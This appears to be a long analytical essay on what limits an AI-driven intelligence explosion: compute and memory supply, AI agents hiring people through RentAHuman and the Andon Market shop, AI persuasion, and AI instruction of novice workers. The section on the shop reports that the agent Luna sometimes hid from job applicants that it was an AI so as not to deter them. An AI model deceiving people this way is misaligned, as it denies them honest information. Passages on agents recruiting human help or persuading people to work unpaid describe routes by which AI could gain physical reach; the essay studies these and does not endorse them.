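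Even if σ is somewhat below 1, AI could still speed up software progress a great deal. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post with nearly the same title as Whitfill and Wu's paper, calculates that unlimited AI researchers would give a speed-up of around 30 times if ρ = −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83). At that speed, a year of software progress would take about twelve days. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to get better data. For instance, a developer could randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' results.

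### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, without waiting for a good estimate of σ. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they assume a given percentage increase in research effort eventually yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. Historically, a 2.7-fold increase in computing power has raised the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume a 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and people, a 6.5-point gain must raise research effort 2.7-fold, or by roughly 15% per point.

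Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current figure at about 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

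That conclusion could easily change. An average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If half of the proportional gain came in the last four points, the latest figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. But the engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also covers only the work people do. If people account for a third of research inputs and compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort by only about 3% a point.

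In standard growth models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible, so he divides research into many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per chip on them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks without any additional AI labor.

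An explosion therefore needs both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough, which in Tadepalli's model means that the return on each must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI's output per chip doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. He estimates it at 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. He measures capability by the length of task, in a skilled person's working hours, that AI can complete in half of its attempts. On his assumptions, each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, and the capability return is 3.45.

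Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied his inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, since it had the lower return in 80% of cases. Getting more thinking out of existing chips may therefore be harder than teaching AI new research tasks. But his model leaves out experimental compute, so its AI researchers never have to wait for an experiment. Including that wait would probably make an explosion harder to achieve.

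### Where more chips come from

If better software alone is not enough, AI research needs more hardware. A data centre needs processors, memory, a building and electricity, and a shortage of any one leaves the others idle. In 2026 the clearest shortage is of memory, particularly high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind placed beside AI processors.

SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker and a supplier to Nvidia, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The company kept about 80% of its latest quarterly revenue as operating profit, which shows how much buyers will pay for memory. Its American competitor Micron had by October committed over 75% of its planned output for fiscal 2027, and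 Samsung expected shortages through 2028, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*.

New plants take years to build and more time to reach full production. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that one $13 billion SK Hynix plant will not start operating until 2030. VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* reports that Micron's next factories should open in 2028, but the company has warned that they will not ease the memory shortage immediately. Manufacturing is also becoming more complex, and it depends partly on know-how that engineers have never written down.

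Lack of money does not seem to be the reason. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year and also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Perhaps more money would not get plants built sooner, or perhaps the company does not want to build too many. In July, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) described investors' fears that the boom would end in oversupply, and a memory maker that expands during a boom still has the factories when demand falls. A lawsuit in progress also accuses the three largest makers of colluding to restrict supply. If that is true, part of the shortage is deliberate. Forecasts of scarcity also suit companies that are selling long-term contracts, so the 2030 date deserves some caution.

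AI developers have obtained more memory without waiting for new plants by outbidding other buyers. Manufacturers shifted production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, and memory for phones and computers became scarce. Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150. As with hired labour, outbidding works better for one buyer than for a whole economy, and the amount of memory that can be diverted from other products is limited.

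Electricity and construction also limit how many chips developers can use, since processors that arrive before the power supply sit unused. Investors worry about delays in building data centres, and Cunningham and colleagues list power among the likely limits on future compute, though they do not estimate when it would bind. They also cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, which is a political limit rather than a physical one.

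The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but there is still a shortage because demand has grown even faster.

### Better software or more factories

Software has contributed almost as much as new chips. The compute needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued with no new hardware, after seven years a developer could do with the same chips what would have taken 700 times as many at the start. But researchers found those savings while their compute for experiments was growing rapidly, so the same rate may not be possible with a fixed number of chips.

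Some other gains are one-off. A developer that uses half its chips to serve customers could double its research compute by dropping those customers, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next chips. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. Improving one part of the work also saves less and less if another part does not improve.

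Larger training runs, more full-size experiments, and algorithms that pay off only at a scale nobody can yet reach all need new plants. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the last problem with an extreme case in which the available training compute limits how much better algorithms can help. Past that limit, further improvements to algorithms add nothing until somebody builds more chips.

Both readings of compute are right, because it limits AI research directly over weeks and is one more manufactured good over years. A developer that wants more experiments next week can move chips from other work, rent some or improve its software. Hiring does not help in that time, because more researchers add thinking, which the developer may already have in excess, and construction workers cannot finish a memory plant in a week. Even memory makers with money, experienced engineers and signed contracts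 give dates of 2028 and 2030 for new plants. Better planning might bring those dates forward, but memory makers have not shown by how much.

Even where compute limits AI research, it may not limit AI's power elsewhere. An AI with all the compute it can use may still lack a factory to build an aircraft or enough patients to test a drug. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI improves rapidly at AI research, mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, without improving as fast at the broader skills that raise economic output. An intelligence explosion of this kind could take place entirely on existing chips and leave most physical work no faster than before.

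## AI agents that hire people: the RentAHuman marketplace and Andon Market

Hiring more people won't finish a memory plant within a week, but a lot of physical work needs no new plant. People already carry parcels, photograph shopfronts and unlock shops for ordinary wages, and in 2026 AI agents began hiring some of them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment card. On RentAHuman, an online marketplace, agents can advertise single errands. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an agent manages a small permanent staff.

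### How an agent hires someone

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. People can post jobs on its website, and software can post them through an API, a set of commands that lets one program operate another. Agents can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools.

According to RentAHuman's home page, the requester, human or AI, states the task, place, budget and proof required. People apply, and the requester checks their profiles and picks one. The worker does the job and sends the evidence. When the requester approves it, the site releases the payment held in escrow. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that an agent can also search the workers by skill, location and hourly rate, and book one directly.

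To find out whether a street is busy on Saturdays, an agent could offer $25, the median price per worker in February, for an hour's count of passers-by and three photographs. It would choose an applicant who lives nearby, check that the photographs match the street, and pay. No one would have to meet, and the worker might never learn what the count was for.

### Many workers and few jobs

Two weeks after it opened, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers, and its home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. A profile only shows that somebody signed up, so the number of jobs and applications is a better measure of the market.

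Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings they could see on 20 February. One listing can be used to hire hundreds of people, for example to follow a social media account, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places, or only one for every 45 registered workers. The listings had drawn 50,953 applications, with a median of 29 per listing.

Requesters seem to have filled very few of the places on offer. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 listings were at least partly filled, but they also attribute 194 of those 295 to nine listings, which makes sense only if 295 is the number of filled places, not listings. On that reading, requesters filled about 2.4% of the places. A "completed" status is also poor evidence that work was done, since 35 of the 37 listings with that status recorded no filled places.

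Workers could do about 92% of the February tasks remotely, according to the site's own data. A later audit, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), gives a better idea of how much physical work requesters wanted, because two people independently labelled every listing and a third settled their disagreements. It covered 981 listings collected on 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman. After removing promotions, offers of services and posts that contained no task, YeckehZaare had 779 tasks, of which 378 (48.5%) required physical action. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779, but the listings do not include the reasons.

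RentAHuman's competitors were doing worse. Human Pages supplied the only listing that did not come from RentAHuman, and GoHireHumans had none. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

It is hard to tell how many of the requesters were AI agents. In February, 99 of the 303 listings came through the API or MCP, but people can use those channels too, and the site labelled the poster of all 99 as human. In the May audit, 72 tasks from 20 displayed names carried an agent or bot label, and one name accounted for half of the tasks. Users or the site assign these labels, so some of the 676 tasks labelled "human" may have come from agents, and people may have written some of the 72.

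With that caution, the tasks labelled as coming from agents did ask for physical work more often:

| Requirement | Agent or bot label (72 tasks) | Human label (676 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Photograph | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Repeated work or checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |

This is consistent with agents hiring people mainly for what software cannot do. But 30 of the 72 tasks were research fieldwork. Without the busiest name, the share of tasks involving repeated work or checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the figure for human requesters. A few customers could have produced the whole pattern, and YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis for a new study.

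Both studies only counted advertisements. Neither measured how many jobs workers finished or how well they did them. The May sample was also not random, and some of the searches used to collect it failed.

The shortage of jobs should not reassure people worried about AI agents getting human help, because few agents in 2026 had both their own money and a goal that called for errands. An agent with both would probably find willing workers within days, at least for simple jobs, and as a single buyer it would hardly affect wages. The application counts do not show how many applicants could do skilled work or would turn up.

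### Checking work from a distance

Requesters rarely accepted a worker's claim without evidence. In the May audit, they asked for written confirmation in 58% of the tasks, photographs in 37%, proof of the worker's identity in 31% and video in 27%. About 70% of the tasks required more than one kind of evidence. Of the 378 physical tasks, 360 also required some proof or repeated checking.

YeckehZaare calls these demands "proof burden" and notes that the advertised price does not show them. A worker may have to show an identity document, use a personal account, or travel somewhere just to photograph the result of a job done online. Listings with more of these demands got slightly fewer applications per place, but the difference disappeared after YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been up. The audit also could not separate proof from the work itself, because in a job such as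 photographing a shopfront, the photograph is both.

AI can reduce part of this cost. A model can look through ten thousand photographs for very little money, while a human supervisor would need weeks. But a worker still has to take each photograph, and it may not show everything the requester needs to know. A photograph can show that a sign stood on the corner at noon, but not that it was still there at four. A picture of a freshly painted wall doesn't show whether the painter used primer. To find out, the requester needs someone to stay and watch, or a second person to test the wall, and both require more physical work.

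Errors matter more when jobs depend on one another. If each of a project's 20 errands goes right 95% of the time, all 20 go right only about 36% of the time. A requester who notices each failure can send someone else, but if a failure stays hidden until the last step, the requester may have to start again. Remote hiring therefore suits work whose result is immediately visible.

Workers, in turn, cannot check the requester. One of the two February researchers applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as the listing required, and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid. This was a single attempt, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

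Mehta and Deshkumar also found listings requesting help with fraud and impersonation, and they estimate that simple screening rules would have flagged about one listing in six. They observe that workers see the task but not its purpose, so few would have a reason to refuse. But hiding the purpose can also hurt the requester. AI managers have so far given quite a few wrong instructions, and workers who don't know what a job is for cannot notice the mistakes.

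### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs is a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents behave in real businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city's Cow Hollow district and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a store and make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, though reports disagree about which. The shop opened in April 2026.

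Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and set the prices and opening hours. It monitors the shop through security cameras and communicates with people by email and phone. It found tradesmen on Yelp to do the decorating, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's coverage. The human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

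Luna recruited those attendants easily. It advertised on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project but had never worked in a shop. It did not always say it was an AI unless the applicant asked, on the grounds that saying so would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) counts three employees, including a part-timer who has been there since the opening.

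People at Andon Labs supplied what Luna could not. The company's three-year lease commits it to $270,000 at the $7,500 a month that bzh.life reports, nearly three times Luna's whole budget. The company also obtained the permits. It legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so when Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs decide what the worker receives. Karnofsky imagined human allies who would officially own the property that AIs used, and Andon Labs openly does much the same.

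Luna had more freedom with purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's website written in the agent's voice, describes Luna approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. According to the post, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and consults "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic questions. This is the shop's own account, so it may make the experiment look more successful than it was.

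### What went wrong in the shop

Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna bought too many scented candles. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It chose a painter in Afghanistan for the shopfront, apparently because the menu of locations was alphabetical.

Luna also struggled to schedule staff. The day after the opening, it lost track of who was supposed to work and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It scheduled too few people for the weekend peak and changed the plan only after discussing it with the team.

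Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar trouble under another agent, Mona. Willison (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas could catch the egg mistake because they knew what a café needs, whereas a stranger hired online to deliver the eggs would have delivered them.

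John Torous and Jill Noorily, from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June. Customers order by picking up a telephone and talking to Luna, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take cash or a card. The visitors spent about two weeks exchanging emails, during which payment links failed and Luna sometimes did not reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

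Except for the breakage, these problems came from a lack of reliable management, which was the binding constraint, rather than a shortage of physical labour. The mugs were on the shelf and a capable person was standing next to them, so a third attendant would have made no difference that day. In the bakery analogy, the oven was hot and the bread was shaped, but the head baker was missing and nobody else was allowed to open the oven.

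The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks and was still unprofitable in August. Luna calculated that it would need to take in around $500 a day to break even, including about $250 for rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a September report from the news site SFGate, says in its headline that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. New boutiques with human managers also fail, and there isn't one on the same street at the same rent to compare with, so the losses are weaker evidence about AI management than the two weeks of emails about mugs.

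### The dismissal

In August Luna dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs believes this was the first time an AI boss had fired a person. Under Luna's own staff handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports, and the agent had kept forgiving the employee.

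Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes other problems besides the lateness. An employee asked to buy snacks on the company card. Luna agreed, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. On another occasion, the employee announced a second trip to the shops, and Luna told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

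People at Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning and then dismissal, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, because Luna thought a conversation would be best. It then proposed a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview and may have lacked the qualifications.

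Accounts differ on how passive Luna had been before this. The Next Web reports that it spent months issuing increasingly serious warnings and arranging extra training, while The Star describes it as routinely forgiving. Both accounts can be true if the warnings had no consequences. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner. Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that Luna could not run the store profitably.

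AI managers are not always too soft. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and says that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. Petersson worries that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. A more ruthless Luna would have dismissed the late employee sooner, but it would still have needed to find a punctual replacement.

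### Persuasion without pay

An AI might also persuade people to work for it without pay. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donation result matters more than the debating one because donating costs people money, unlike agreeing with an argument. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will have no real edge in persuading people to act against their self-interest, but only somewhat, because a donor who likes the cause may feel that the money was well spent.

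Getting someone to donate is still very different from getting them to work. A donor agrees once, and the act takes a minute and requires no skill. The persuader knows immediately whether it succeeded, because the payment arrives. An unpaid helper who is supposed to turn up every morning for six months has to agree again each morning, after talking to friends who think it's a strange way to spend time. If the work needs a skill, the persuader also has far fewer people to ask.

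As a crude comparison, wages, warnings and extra training did not get one employee at Andon Market to arrive on time for most shifts. This does not show that a better persuader would fail, because Luna may be less persuasive than the systems in the experiment and did not try very hard. Charities and political movements get years of unpaid work from volunteers, but they do it through meetings, friendships and shared beliefs, and one successful conversation only starts that process.

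Persuasion might be more useful for raising money to pay for labour. An AI that is three times as good as a canvasser at collecting donations can spend the proceeds on wages, which are a more dependable way to get a shelf stocked than persuasion alone. It can also hold thousands of conversations at once, so even a low success rate could bring in a lot of money.

People can persuade AI managers too. In an earlier project, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop at Anthropic's offices, where employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded another Andon Labs vending agent to give away its entire stock. If workers can persuade an AI employer this way, it will end up paying them for work they haven't done.

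### What better models would change

So far, AI agents can hire people for short errands with a visible result, and with human backup they can keep a shop staffed and open most of the time. Comparing Luna with how a competent human manager would do the same job from another city helps show which of the agents' difficulties will last.

That manager would not lose the staff handbook, order 1,000 toilet seat covers for one bathroom, or drop out of contact while a customer waited to pay. Developers can probably fix many of these faults, which lie in present models and the software around them. Claudius already did better in the second phase of its project. With a newer model, inventory tools, customer records and working payment links, its revenue rose and most of its loss-making weeks disappeared. The Next Web reported that its judgement did not improve, and Anthropic still found it worryingly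 naive about contracts and impostors.

A human manager working remotely would also have to deal with the late employee, interview strangers, wonder whether the photographs showed everything, and wait for a replacement to start. Every employer has these problems, and firms have long reduced them with foremen, references, probation periods and bonuses. Better models could reduce them further, because much of supervision is thinking. A human foreman has to divide attention among a whole crew, whereas an AI could give each worker their own supervisor to answer questions all day. The worker's travel, hours and reliability would still limit the work.

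A person or company has to take legal responsibility for the lease and the employment contracts, because an AI system cannot be a legal employer, however well it manages. That person or company can also stop the AI. Andon Labs reviews what Luna does with its staff and says that it would step in over anything illegal or unethical. The strength of this barrier depends on the people and rules involved, since a less careful company might not step in, and governments could make such oversight compulsory or let it lapse.

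RentAHuman and Andon Market provide little evidence about hiring on a large scale. An AI that directed 200,000 people on a construction project would have to coordinate trades that can't start until others finish, on sites where a hidden mistake can delay work by months. Luna lost the rota even though it had only a handful of employees, whose tasks hardly depended on each other.

In both cases, the recruits also knew how to do the work already. Luna did not have to teach anyone to restock a shelf, and photographing a shopfront takes no training. An AI that needs a weld, a circuit board or a cell culture must either find someone with the skill and pay what they could earn elsewhere, or try to talk a beginner through it.

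## Can AI instruction make unskilled hands skilled?

If AI could talk beginners through skilled work, a shortage of trained people would matter much less. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that using AI to direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, before robots take over the work. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

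In one scenario, manual workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones. An AI would watch each worker and give advice during the job, so an apprentice electrician might hear "not that cable" before cutting the wrong one. The AI would also use the recordings to improve how the whole factory runs, and when one worker fell behind, it would adjust many workers' plans at once.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

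The estimate multiplies factors of 2 for better workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for more manual workers. The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to "about 10X".

The first factor comes from studies of how much output varies between workers in the same firm. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar assume a bell curve and extrapolate to a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740. That worker would produce 1.6 times the average, or 1.9 times based on a second study. They note that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but pay depends on the city and the employer as well as on skill.

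These studies show that some workers produce more than others, but not that instruction would close the gap. A bricklayer may be fast because of twenty years of practice, a strong back or a well-organised site. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. For example, a footnote in the online version of *The Industrial Explosion* cites a study that valued performance in dollars and found that a worker three standard deviations above average was 25 times as productive as the median worker.

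Three papers that Davidson and Hadshar used suggest that a firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as an average firm. They went no higher than two standard deviations because AI without advanced robots would improve a firm's planning much sooner than its equipment. One of the three papers seems to be Syverson's *What Determines Productivity* (2011). According to a blog summary of Syverson's work, the top tenth of plants in a typical narrow American industry make almost twice as much as the bottom tenth from the same inputs. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that gap implies that a plant two standard deviations above the middle is about 1.7 times as productive as the middle plant, which matches the low end of the range. The same summary reports wider gaps in China and India, largely because many firms there are very unproductive,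 so better management might achieve more in those countries.

Davidson and Hadshar cite no source for the last factor, saying only that office workers moving into manual jobs "could easily be another 2X". The number of manual workers might well double, but with the same machines their output would not. In the earlier calculation with unlimited thinking and fixed capital, doubling physical labour raised output by about a quarter at σ = 0.3 and by a third at σ = 0.5. A night shift would help in workshops that now close at five, but many steel mills and chemical plants already run around the clock.

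| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | Lower values |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.25 |
| Product | 12 | 3.2 |

The factors also depend on each other. Well-run firms get more from the same number of people partly because they hire better people and train them, so multiplying 2 by 3 probably counts some of the gain twice. The extra manual workers would be former accountants and programmers, who would lower average skill until the instruction worked. But Davidson and Hadshar say AI direction might make people better than today's best workers, which would raise the total.

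They are more cautious elsewhere in the same note. In a footnote to their estimate of how quickly robots could build more robots, they call applying the full factor of 6 from workers and firms "aggressive", because new factories are hard to build quickly. That difficulty also affects human workers once the existing factories are fully staffed.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The largest experiment on whether AI can teach hands-on laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices acquire laboratory skills that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned access to both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,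 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five biology tasks in an equipped laboratory, without a teacher. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence.

This result barely constrains the size of the effect, because only nine people succeeded. If four more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 10.4% and AI would have looked helpful, though that lead could also have been luck. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

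Hong and colleagues planned the trial around much higher success rates than it produced: 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The forecasters were wrong about how many beginners would finish, but the advantage they expected from AI, a little over twofold, is still within the trial's uncertainty interval.

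Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more of its members reached the step. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. It also measures the chance of success, not output per hour, so it cannot replace Davidson and Hadshar's factor of 2 for better workers.

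The participants' habits help explain why the models did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, so the models had only their typed text to work from. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group lost confidence in the models, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture.

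Clumsy hands were only part of the problem. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor because it relies on tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but have not written down, but more than half of the internet group managed it. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for supplies sooner than the internet group did, but its requests were correct no more often. An expert might have noticed the mistake, but a beginner had little reason to doubt a confident answer. Better models could avoid those failures, because they were mistakes in thinking.

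The trial is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now. GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks, so success in the trial does not show that someone could do the whole job alone.

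### Ultrasound scans by non-experts

Guidance has worked much better in ultrasound. The operator presses a probe against the patient's body and tilts it until a useful picture appears, which normally takes a lot of training. In *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (*JAMA Cardiology*, 2025), Baloescu, Bailitz, Cheema and colleagues had nurses, medical assistants and other health workers use AI guidance to scan 176 patients who were short of breath. An expert also scanned each patient without AI. A panel of five experts judged the images blind and found 98.3% of the AI-guided scans good enough for diagnosis. The difference from the expert scans was not statistically significant.

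The software shows the operator where to place the probe and what the image should look like. As the probe moves, the software labels the anatomy on the screen and displays an image quality score, then records automatically when the score is high enough. If a minute passes without a good image, it offers to save the best one so far.

The operators were not complete beginners. According to the study's supplement, the non-physicians had 2.5 hours of supervised practice, and physicians who already knew lung ultrasound made 38 of the 176 scans. Excluding the physicians' scans would hardly change the result, because only three scans fell short. Even if the other staff made all three, 135 of their 138 scans were good enough.

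Heart scans are harder, because the operator has to find precise views through the gaps between the ribs. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 adults. Experts judged 98.8% of the scans adequate for questions such as whether the heart's main pumping chamber was working properly. The review notes that an adequate picture doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis or a healthier patient. But picture quality is the right measure here, because taking the picture is the part of the job that depends on the operator's hands. The review *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* cites randomised trials in which live AI guidance made novices faster or improved their images.

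Results can be much worse outside those studies. *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* followed 181 patients in rural and remote communities. The operators, who had online lessons, one day in a laboratory and online mentoring, got diagnostic images from 72% of views beside the breastbone and 55% of views near the tip of the heart. Body size also affected the results, and *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* reports similar trouble with patients who are obese or have chronic lung disease. AI advice on tilting the probe is less useful when no angle gives a clear picture.

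### Assembly and repair

The evidence from factories, repair shops and building sites is much weaker, and nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI guidance in any of them. The closest study is a small experiment on everyday tasks, *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which 12 students made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and applied a tourniquet. Each student did every task under three conditions: with only a short description of the goal, with paper instructions, and with an AI guide that spoke and displayed its advice through a headset.

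Bellos and colleagues report that AI help improved task completion. But the sessions lasted less than five minutes on average, and each student did the same task three times, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Making tea, one of the four tasks, is a weak test of whether AI can replace an apprenticeship. Applying a tourniquet is the most relevant of the four, since mistakes matter and most people have never done it.

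A project in Berlin addressed a more industrial job, taking apart a workstation computer. In *AI-based worker guidance in assembly and disassembly operations*, Chavan and Krüger (2026) had experts wear camera glasses and explain each step as they worked. Software turned the explanation into a map of which steps must come before others, and an expert corrected it. As someone else does the job, the system detects which steps are complete and recommends the next one.

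With one expert demonstration, the system recommended a correct next step 76% of the time, and with four, 84%. Chavan and Krüger consider this accurate enough for advice that a worker can overrule. An experienced technician would probably ignore a bad suggestion, but at 84% accuracy, a beginner who followed every instruction would get about three wrong ones in a 20-step job. The test used recorded video, so it did not measure whether anyone worked faster or made fewer mistakes.

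The system needed little expert time, which is the more promising result. A demonstration lasts about 20 minutes, and processing it takes roughly an hour. If the guidance worked, one technician could provide instructions for thousands of workers in an afternoon, including some of the know-how that never gets into a manual.

Written instructions alone can fail badly when the reader cannot check them against the object. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind participants used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble and troubleshoot products. They completed less than half of the work correctly and spent a substantial part of their time dealing with AI failures. Blind users face difficulties that a sighted factory worker does not, so the figure is weak evidence about workers in general, but it does show how much sighted people correct for unclear manuals.

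A camera helps only if the AI can interpret the video. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025) tested AI systems on first-person video of practical tasks and found that they had substantial room for improvement, including in spotting mistakes. Newer models may well do better.

### Why ultrasound is easier to teach

Ultrasound software receives exactly what the doctor needs, because the purpose of the scan is to produce the image on the screen. In the laboratory trial, the models received only what participants chose to type or photograph. Live cameras of the kind Davidson and Hadshar imagine would remove part of that disadvantage but, like the photographs on RentAHuman, would not show hidden faults such as a crack inside a weld.

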